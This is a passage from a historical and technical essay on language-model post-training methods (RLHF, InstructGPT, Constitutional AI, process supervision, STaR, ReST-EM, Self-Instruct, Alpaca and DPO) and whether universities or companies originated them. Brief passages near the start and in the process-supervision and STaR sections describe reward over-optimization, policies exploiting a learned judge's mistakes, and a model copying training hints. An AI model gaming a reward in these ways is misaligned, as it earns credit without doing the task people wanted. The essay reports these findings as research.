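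The researchers also measured over-optimization by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first. As the policies moved further from the supervised model, the predicted reward kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

This work was expensive for 2020. Training the larger model by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of running one graphics processor for 320 days. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. PPO also required four networks at once: the policy, the reward model, the value function and the frozen supervised model for the KL penalty. All four were the same size in this project, so the largest run involved nearly 27 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues said they could not afford to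 collect an equal amount of high-quality human demonstrations, so they could not test whether imitation would have done as well for the same money.

### InstructGPT and customers' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues used this procedure to train InstructGPT, but on many tasks instead of one. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and their labelers ranked replies to about 33,000 prompts. The labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good behaviour. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

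These comparisons favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because most of the test prompts came from customers already using an early version of it. When the researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, the results hardly changed.

Reinforcement learning made the model worse on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax. They reduced it by adding a third term to the objective,

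$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big],$$

which rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the lost performance and lowered the reward. Their larger reward models were also a problem. Training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so even the largest policy learned from a reward model with 6 billion.

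In one experiment, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Any university could download the public collections, but only OpenAI had its customers' prompts. The comparison also favored InstructGPT because OpenAI tested the models on prompts from its own customers.

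InstructGPT's final training run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, equal to 60 days at a thousand trillion operations per second. A processor that sustained a tenth of that speed would need 600 days. A well-funded university could have arranged that much computing, but it could not have obtained the GPT-3 parameters needed for the run.

Other companies soon followed the InstructGPT recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) calls its steps canonical. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, still used supervised fine-tuning and PPO, but repeated the feedback stage over several rounds and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

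### Constitutional AI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two co-authors of the GPT-2 experiments. Anthropic trained its early assistants on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harm, and they often avoided difficult questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted an assistant that would explain its objections to a harmful request, and they set out to train it without human labels for harm. People would instead specify the values in a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution.

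In the first, supervised phase, the researchers start with an assistant that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless, and give it a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. They then ask it to criticize its answer using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and to rewrite the answer in response to that criticism. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

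The second phase is close to RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which is better under a given principle. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label, so if it gives the first answer 80%, the reward model trains towards a preference of 0.8. The reward model learns about harm from these labels and about helpfulness from human comparisons, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

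In Anthropic's tests, crowdworkers talked to pairs of models and chose the better replies. They judged the 52-billion-parameter Constitutional AI model less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF models of similar helpfulness, and the model was rarely evasive. The researchers had told these workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were harmless, but the labelers for the older models had not received that instruction. Some of the difference may come from this change.

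The method still relied heavily on human feedback. Anthropic used more than 130,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, and the assistant that wrote the first answers had itself been trained with RLHF. But Anthropic no longer had to collect new human labels about harm whenever it changed the rules, which was one of its stated reasons for developing the method.

Criticizing and rewriting an answer before training on it also had a precedent. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (April 2022), written partly by researchers at New York University, describes a method in which a person criticizes an answer, the model produces several revisions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the revision that best follows the criticism. They first tested whether models could use such feedback by asking them to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded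 38.5% of the time, and a version with about 350 million parameters 1.0%. This suggests that a laboratory with only small models could have invented Constitutional AI's first phase and wrongly concluded that it did not work. The New York researchers avoided this problem by using OpenAI's large models through its paid interface.

### Feedback on each step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Outcome supervision would reward this solution because it checks only the final answer, while process supervision would mark the cancellation as an error.

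In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on the steps of a model's solution with feedback on its final answer, using GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Labelers looked for the first significant error in a solution, meaning a step that was wrong or that made the right answer unreachable unless the model later undid it. Every step before it counted as correct and every later step as incorrect. The researchers used both kinds of feedback to train reward models, which could then pick the best of many sampled solutions or guide reinforcement learning.

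Outcome feedback, which judges only the final answer, and process feedback, which judges each step, produced about equally accurate final answers, and outcome feedback needed far fewer labels. But low rates of faulty reasoning required either process feedback or a reward model that approximated it. Reward models trained only on final answers were a fair approximation, probably because a wrong step in school arithmetic seldom leads to the right answer. The best system cut the error rate on final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share containing a reasoning error fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback is usually suitable where a program or a quick look can confirm the answer, and process feedback where neither can.

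Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023). They applied a model based on GPT-4 to MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Their labelers produced PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers also stopped at the first error in each solution.

After each step, OpenAI's process reward model predicts whether the step is correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) sets out the rule for scoring a whole solution, which multiplies the probabilities:

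$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{K} P(\text{step } t \text{ is correct} \mid \text{problem and steps up to } t).$$

Ten step scores of 0.98, multiplied together, give a solution a score of 0.82. If just one of those steps scores 0.2 instead, the solution's score falls to 0.17.

OpenAI sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and used a reward model to choose one, without using reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote them. The process reward model, trained on feedback about individual steps, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Because the two reward models had trained on different solutions, this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the type of feedback. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both, with labels from the large process reward model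 instead of humans. Feedback on steps again produced better results.

The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. DeepMind found little difference in final answers on easy problems, while OpenAI found a clear difference on hard problems, using a stronger model and many more labels. Step labels plausibly matter more on hard problems, where a model has more steps in which to go wrong and more ways to reach a right answer by bad reasoning. But the model, the problems and the number of labels all differed between the two studies, so neither paper can show which difference mattered most.

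Later work gives some reason for caution about process reward models. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, so a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes, as it can with any other reward model.

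The idea of checking individual steps has partly academic origins. *Intelligent Tutoring Goes to School in the Big City* (1997), by Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, described an algebra tutor from Carnegie Mellon University that followed pupils' work step by step. In June 2022, five months before DeepMind's paper, a team from Peking University and Microsoft published a step-aware verifier for language models in *On the Advance of Making Language Models Better Reasoners*. Li and colleagues labeled steps automatically by comparing them with steps in solutions that had reached the right answer. DeepMind deserves credit for the first careful comparison of process and outcome feedback on language models, and OpenAI for the large human-labeled dataset.

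### Which inputs universities lacked

The usual explanation for the companies' lead is that universities lacked large base models, money for labelers, and engineers who could run reinforcement learning with several models at once. This explanation fits some of the methods better than others:

| Method | Hardest input for a university to get | How outside groups later got it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and descriptive text, 2019 | Probably none: OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and 5,000 choices were enough | Not needed |
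| Summaries, 2020 | A good base model with several billion parameters; thousands of hours of labeling | Open models from 2021; OpenAI's released comparisons |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3's parameters; real customers' prompts | Open models; prompts written by volunteers or other models |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | A large assistant already trained with RLHF | Open chat models |
| Process supervision, 2022–2023 | A base model close to GPT-4; hundreds of thousands of step labels | PRM800K; automatic labels |

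The first row does not fit the explanation well. A university group could have run the style experiments in 2019, and Böhm and colleagues did run their own summarization study. Engineering may have been the obstacle for other groups. Ziegler and colleagues complained that a bug in any part of their online system could break the whole training process. Their released code covered only the simpler version, in which all labeling comes before training, and worked only with a 124-million-parameter model.

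Open replications help separate the effects of the inputs, because later groups had only some of them. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois and colleagues at Stanford ran PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had released that February. They replaced human labelers with commercial language models, which they estimated to be about 50 times cheaper, and reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised training. A university had RLHF working within months of getting a capable base model and cheap labels, which makes it hard to argue that engineering alone had kept universities out.

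Matching OpenAI's results still took engineering work. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues from Hugging Face and several academic groups, reproduced the summarization work using OpenAI's released comparisons and open models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. As in the original, larger models gained more, and the team's two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The paper lists more than 20 implementation details that the team had to get right. The reproduction came three and a half years after the original paper, but some of that delay must reflect a lack of interest, since few people outside the companies cared about RLHF before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

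The cost of labels remained a problem. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that doubts about RLHF lasted longest among open groups, which could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. He says they also struggled to reproduce, or even find out about, basic techniques that companies kept to themselves. Both replications depended on something a company had paid for. Stanford used Meta's model and bought its labels from commercial models, and the summarization team used comparisons made by OpenAI's labelers. Publishing the data therefore did much to help outsiders check the method, but OpenAI never published the comparisons behind InstructGPT.

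## STaR and training on model-written text, 2022–2024

University groups that could not pay for thousands of human-written examples could have a language model write them cheaply instead. Much of what a model writes is wrong, and two university-led projects dealt with this in different ways in 2022. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from Stanford, had a model write out its reasoning and kept only the reasoning that reached a known right answer. Self-Instruct, led from the University of Washington, had a model write new tasks and complete them, and filtered the results only lightly.

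### How STaR works

Researchers already knew that language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, called a rationale or chain of thought. Paying people to write thousands of rationales is expensive, and putting a few in the prompt usually worked less well than fine-tuning a model on answers alone. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) needed only a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples.

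In STaR, the model receives worked examples and a question, then writes a rationale followed by an answer. If the answer is right, the researchers keep the rationale. If it is wrong, they repeat the question with the right answer marked and ask for a rationale that leads to it, a step they call rationalization. They delete this hint before training, so the example looks as if the model had reached the answer unaided. They then fine-tune the model on everything they kept, use the improved model to write new rationales, and repeat until accuracy levels off. Each round starts from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting.

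Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong, and the loop would stall once the model stopped solving new ones.

### Filtering as a policy gradient

Discarding wrong answers looks like ordinary data cleaning, but it is close to the REINFORCE algorithm that Williams described in 1992. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For questions $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, the policy gradient is

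$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{(\hat r_i, \hat y_i) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_i)}\big[\, \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log \pi(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i) \,\big],$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the model's rationale, $\hat y_i$ its answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented batch of four questions:

| Question | Model's reasoning | Right answer | Reward | Effect on the policy |
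|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bags of 4 apples, 2 eaten | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10 | 10 | 1 | Makes this solution more likely |
| 2 boxes of 2 pencils | 2 boxes + 2 pencils = 4 | 4 | 1 | Makes this solution more likely |
| 2 pens at $2 each, 1 book at $5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 9 | 0 | None |
| 18 birds, half leave, 3 return | 18 − 3 = 15 | 12 | 0 | None |

The zeros remove the last two rows, so the gradient is the sum of $\nabla \log \pi$ over the first two solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on those two solutions would compute the same sum. A laboratory can therefore do a simple kind of reinforcement learning with an ordinary fine-tuning program, without a reward model or a value function. RLVR is a later form of the same idea.

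The batch also shows two weaknesses. First, the pencil solution earns the full reward even though it adds boxes to pencils and is right only by luck, a problem shared with other outcome supervision. Second, the wrong solutions have no effect because there is no baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, they would count as −0.5, and training would make them less likely.

STaR only approximates this gradient. It takes the model's most likely response to each question instead of a random sample, which reduces noise but explores fewer kinds of reasoning. It also takes many training steps on the same batch, as PPO does. Rationalization departs further from the formula because its examples come from a model that has been given the answer. Zelikman and colleagues left STaR's exact relationship to reinforcement learning for later work, and *RL-STaR* (2024) still described the theory behind the method as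 largely unexplored.

### Results on a small open model

The Stanford group used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from the volunteer research collective EleutherAI. They chose it because its weights and fine-tuning code were public and it was large enough to write passable rationales.

Their main test was CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. GPT-J got 36.6% right when prompted with worked examples and 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. GPT-3, about 30 times larger and fine-tuned on answers alone, had scored 73.0% in another group's paper. The comparison with GPT-3 mixes a difference in size with a difference in method, and the researchers did not apply STaR to GPT-3 in this experiment. The gain from 60.0% to 72.5% on the same model is better evidence for the method, though it may be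 slightly overstated because the researchers reported their best result on the development questions.

In arithmetic, the model added numbers of up to five digits, writing out each column and carry. After 16 rounds it got 89.5% right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without any working. Prompting alone had solved fewer than 1% of two-digit sums, and one round with rationalization raised that to 32%. STaR did much less well on school word problems from GSM8K, reaching 10.7% against 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers, and rationalization hardly helped.

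STaR also needs a model that can already reason a little. In the first round, the model has to get some answers right by more than chance, and GPT-2 could not do this even on arithmetic. Questions with only two options are also a problem, because guesses are right half the time and fill the training set with bad reasoning. Even on CommonsenseQA, some rationales explained nothing. When a question asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, and chose "increased knowledge". When the researchers included examples with hints in the training data, the model sometimes learned to copy the hint. In one case it argued for an airport and then answered "train station", which was the marked option.

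### Stanford's method and its debts

STaR's four authors all listed Stanford's computer science department as their affiliation. Eric Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu were equal lead authors, and Wu also listed Google Research. The authors thanked Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to the company's AI chips. They ran the experiments on a single node of those chips and said that limited computing kept them from searching more thoroughly for good training settings. STaR can fairly be called a Stanford method, but Google supplied the computing and part of one lead author's time, and EleutherAI supplied the model.

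The idea for STaR's loop came from another university. Zelikman and colleagues named Expert Iteration as an inspiration, an algorithm that Anthony, Tian and Barber developed at University College London for the board game Hex (*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, 2017). In Expert Iteration, a neural network, the apprentice, picks moves quickly. A slower tree search, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations to find better moves, and the apprentice trains to imitate them. The improved apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger too. Starting with no knowledge of how to play well, the system learned to beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. STaR kept the cycle of generating, selecting and imitating, but it uses a fixed list of answers instead of a search, so its "expert" does not improve.

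*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, by Polu, Han and colleagues, appeared in February 2022, a month before STaR, and applied the same cycle to a language model. Four of its six authors worked at OpenAI. The team trained a 774-million-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They sampled proofs, kept the successful ones, fine-tuned the base model on them and repeated. Over eight rounds, the share of unseen library theorems that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The paper attributed expert iteration to David Silver and his co-authors at DeepMind, whereas the Stanford paper credited Anthony's group.

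Zelikman and colleagues cited the OpenAI paper and noted that it required much more than STaR, including formal proofs, many samples per problem, a separate value function and a model already trained on a large body of mathematics. They also claimed that STaR was, to their knowledge, the first technique to let a pretrained language model repeatedly use its own abilities to improve itself. That claim is hard to defend unless OpenAI's theorem prover is treated as a special case. STaR's clearer contributions were making the loop work on ordinary language using only an answer key, and adding rationalization.

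### ReST-EM at Google DeepMind

The best public test of this kind of loop on a company's large models came in December 2023, when Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues introduced ReST-EM (reinforced self-training with expectation-maximization) in *Beyond Human Data*. All the authors were at Google DeepMind, and one of the three project leaders was also at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The team trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS.

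Each round solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy from the previous round, which stays fixed while $\pi_\theta$ trains. Suppose that on one problem $\pi_t$ writes a right solution A 30% of the time, another right solution B 10% of the time, and wrong solutions otherwise. With a reward of 0 or 1, training aims at a policy that writes A 75% of the time and B 25%, the same proportions with the wrong solutions removed. Expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure, guarantees that exact rounds of this kind never lower the chance of success on the training problems taken together. It guarantees nothing about new problems. On APPS, a second round made test results worse, probably because the model had overfitted to so few problems.

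On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model reached 41.9% after three rounds. One round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. The researchers also compared training the model on its own solutions with training it on human-written ones, using one solution for each of about 5,000 problems, and the model's own solutions worked better. They suggested this was because those solutions were closer to what the model would naturally write.

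The effect of model size is the important result for the question of transfer. Earlier work on GSM8K had found that self-training helped larger models less. ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the larger, and on APPS by 5.6 and 6.4. The larger model clearly still gained, but differences of less than a point don't show that the method works better at scale.

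STaR's core method transferred, but some of its details did not. Zelikman and colleagues had found that sampling more randomly, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 (a setting for how freely the model departs from its most likely words), produced too many right answers with wrong reasoning and made the model worse. They used rationalization instead. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rationalization greatly increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning, so they dropped it and sampled at 0.7. The two groups used different models and problems, and a stronger model may reach right answers by luck less often. A team that had copied the Stanford recipe exactly might have wrongly concluded that the method did not transfer.

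### What the Strawberry report supports

Singh and colleagues discussed STaR at length and listed its differences from their own method, ReST-EM, in a table. But they presented ReST-EM as a modification of ReST, a self-training method published earlier in 2023. They ran experiments on PaLM 2 and did not report that Google had trained a product this way. Their paper is good evidence that the training loop shared by STaR and ReST-EM works on larger models, but weaker evidence that Google adopted a Stanford method.

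The more famous evidence is a July 2024 Reuters report, *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*. An unnamed source told Reuters that Strawberry, a secret OpenAI project on reasoning, had similarities to STaR. The internal document that Reuters saw described what the project aimed to do but not how it worked, and OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly address questions about it. Noah Goodman, a co-author of STaR, told Reuters that the method could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, but he had no affiliation with OpenAI and was not familiar with Strawberry.

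The source's remark supports the claim that the two methods share some steps. OpenAI's researchers could plausibly have taken something from the Stanford paper, but OpenAI had published its own loop of sampling, filtering and retraining before STaR appeared, so they could have reached something similar from the company's own theorem-proving work. Nothing in the report establishes that they ran STaR's procedure when training a model.

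The Decoder's *OpenAI's Strawberry project reportedly cracks over 90% of tough math contest problems* (2024) added that Quiet-STaR, a successor to STaR that trains a model to generate reasons at every point in a text, could be shortened to "Q*", Strawberry's earlier name. This is weak evidence of a link, because rumours about Q* began in autumn 2023 and Quiet-STaR appeared in March 2024.

STaR's use in research is much easier to establish. *RL-STaR* lists several extensions of it, including one that also learns from wrong solutions by training a checker on them. *EpiCaR* (2026) still used STaR as its main iterative baseline, but noted that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

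### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

STaR needs questions with known answers, but a request such as writing a polite email has no known answer. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write the requests as well as the answers. They came from the University of Washington, Tehran Polytechnic, Arizona State University, Johns Hopkins University and Ai2. They and their labmates wrote 175 example tasks. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six written by people and two by the model, and asked it for more. GPT-3 then produced an input and an output for each new task. A program discarded instructions too similar to existing ones and outputs that were obviously malformed, but nothing checked whether the answers were right.

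This produced about 52,000 instructions. One author inspected 200 and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this noisy data still raised its score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unseen language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8. GPT-3's initial score was low partly because it often failed to stop writing when it should have. On 252 new practical tasks, judged by co-authors of the paper, the fine-tuned model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than the same InstructGPT model. OpenAI had trained that version on human demonstrations without PPO, and its later versions did better.

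Generating the data cost about $600 and fine-tuning cost $338, both paid to OpenAI. A university group could therefore test its idea on a 175-billion-parameter model, a larger scale than is usually associated with academic experiments. But the group never had the model itself, because OpenAI did the fine-tuning through its paid interface, and it did not disclose details such as which parameters changed. Wang and colleagues also warned that the method might work best on large models, which would limit its value for groups without access to one.

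Stanford's Alpaca learned from a stronger model's text, a form of distillation, whereas GPT-3 in Self-Instruct learned from its own. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with Self-Instruct's 175 tasks, simplified its procedure and used text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, to write 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA in three hours on eight graphics processors, for less than $100. This is a clear case of one group using another's method, because *Alpaca* describes exactly what was taken from Self-Instruct and what was changed.

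In a blind comparison by the five student authors, Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89. The test was small and covered only single replies, and the group noted that Alpaca invented facts more often than the OpenAI model. The low price also left out most of the cost, since Meta had paid for the pretraining and OpenAI had paid for the human feedback behind the answers that Alpaca imitated. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that Alpaca "depends directly and critically on existing works". They prohibited commercial use, partly because LLaMA's licence did and partly because OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

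Meta's researchers soon tried to do without a stronger model's answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human-written web documents as the answers and had a LLaMA model write an instruction to fit each one. The model then selected the best pairs for its own fine-tuning. After two rounds, it beat every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that, unlike Alpaca itself, did not rely on distillation.

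## Direct preference optimization and its adoption, 2023–2026

Alpaca learned only by imitating good answers. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 most open models described as aligned had likewise only gone through SFT, while many groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF. That month, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) released the Stanford paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They trained a policy on preference pairs with a single loss function, and the policy generated no text during training.

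### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the RLHF objective. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimize:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right].$$

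Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$, the partition function, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

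$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so only the first term matters. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Ziegler and colleagues had noted the same formula in 2019, without writing out the constant.

The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. RLHF avoids the sum by searching for a good policy with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

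$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward is now a log-ratio, which measures how much more probable a response is under the optimal policy than under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

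$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to replace $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjust its parameters so that the labelers' actual choices come out as probable. This means minimizing

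$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,] \big) \Big],$$

where $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is a response's log-ratio under the policy in training.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that for any reward, there is a log-ratio that predicts the same choices and has the same optimal policy. Rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt are equivalent in both respects, and each family of such rewards contains exactly one that is a pure log-ratio. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

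Most of the components were older, including Bradley and Terry's preference model and the KL penalty that Jaques and her co-authors had used. The Stanford group cited four earlier papers for the closed-form optimal policy, from a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal to work on language models from 2022 and 2023. The new step was to put the rearranged formula into the preference model, where the intractable sum cancels out.

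### One preference pair

Of the two moon-landing replies for a six-year-old, the labeler chose the one about the rocket over the one about the Apollo program. After some training, the chosen reply might have a log-ratio of +2, so the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does. The rejected reply might have a log-ratio of −1, or about 0.37 times its reference probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between them is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The logistic function converts this margin to a 57% predicted chance that the labeler prefers the rocket reply, and the loss is $-\log 0.574 \approx 0.55$.

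The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. Each step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and the weight $\sigma(-m)$ makes the step larger when the policy has the pair in the wrong order:

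| Situation | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| The example above | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Wrong order | −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Both replies less likely | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The weight matters in practice. Without it, Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen replies and lowering that of rejected ones. On summarization, the resulting model broke down and repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

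The last row of the table shows a weakness. Both replies have become less probable, but the loss is the same as in the example because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. The lost probability must go to other responses, which no labeler has judged. According to Lambert, the probability of chosen replies can drift down in real training runs even as the margin grows.

### The original tests

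Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, using models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the sentiment test, a version of GPT-2 received the first few tokens of a film review and had to continue it positively. A sentiment classifier replaced the human labelers, so the researchers knew the true reward and could measure how much each method earned at a given KL distance from the reference model. Across 22 training runs, DPO earned the most reward at every distance, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had the true reward, so its poor result suggests that PPO was optimizing badly, which better tuning might have fixed.

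For summarization, the group trained GPT-J, the same model as in STaR, on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, with both models sampling at temperature 0, PPO's best setting. PPO's summaries got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's declined less. On news articles, which neither model had been trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

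The group also asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare the summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. Two volunteers who saw the same pair agreed only 65% of the time, about as often as volunteers agreed with GPT-4, so GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a human judge on this task.

The dialogue test is weaker evidence because the researchers had no working PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a publicly available one but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B. Instead, they compared DPO with a compute-intensive method that samples 128 replies and returns the one a reward model scores highest, which they treated as a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did as well or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the replies labelers had preferred in the dataset.

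GPT-4 was the judge here too, and it made some obvious mistakes. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model gave the answer nine, followed by a rambling explanation of an imaginary "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 chose the dataset's preferred reply, "11", and called it accurate.

These tests gave good evidence that DPO, a simple method, worked on small models. They did not show that it could beat well-tuned PPO, and the researchers left testing on much larger models to future work.

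### A Stanford method tested on company data

DPO's six authors all worked at Stanford, and Stefano Ermon also listed the CZ Biohub as an affiliation. Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell contributed equally as lead authors. Rafailov derived the loss and Mitchell wrote the first implementation. Funding came partly from a US Office of Naval Research grant and a seed grant from Stanford programs, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models provided some of the computing. DPO is clearly academic under the byline and employer rules, and it is also academic under the resource rule in terms of staff time and computing.

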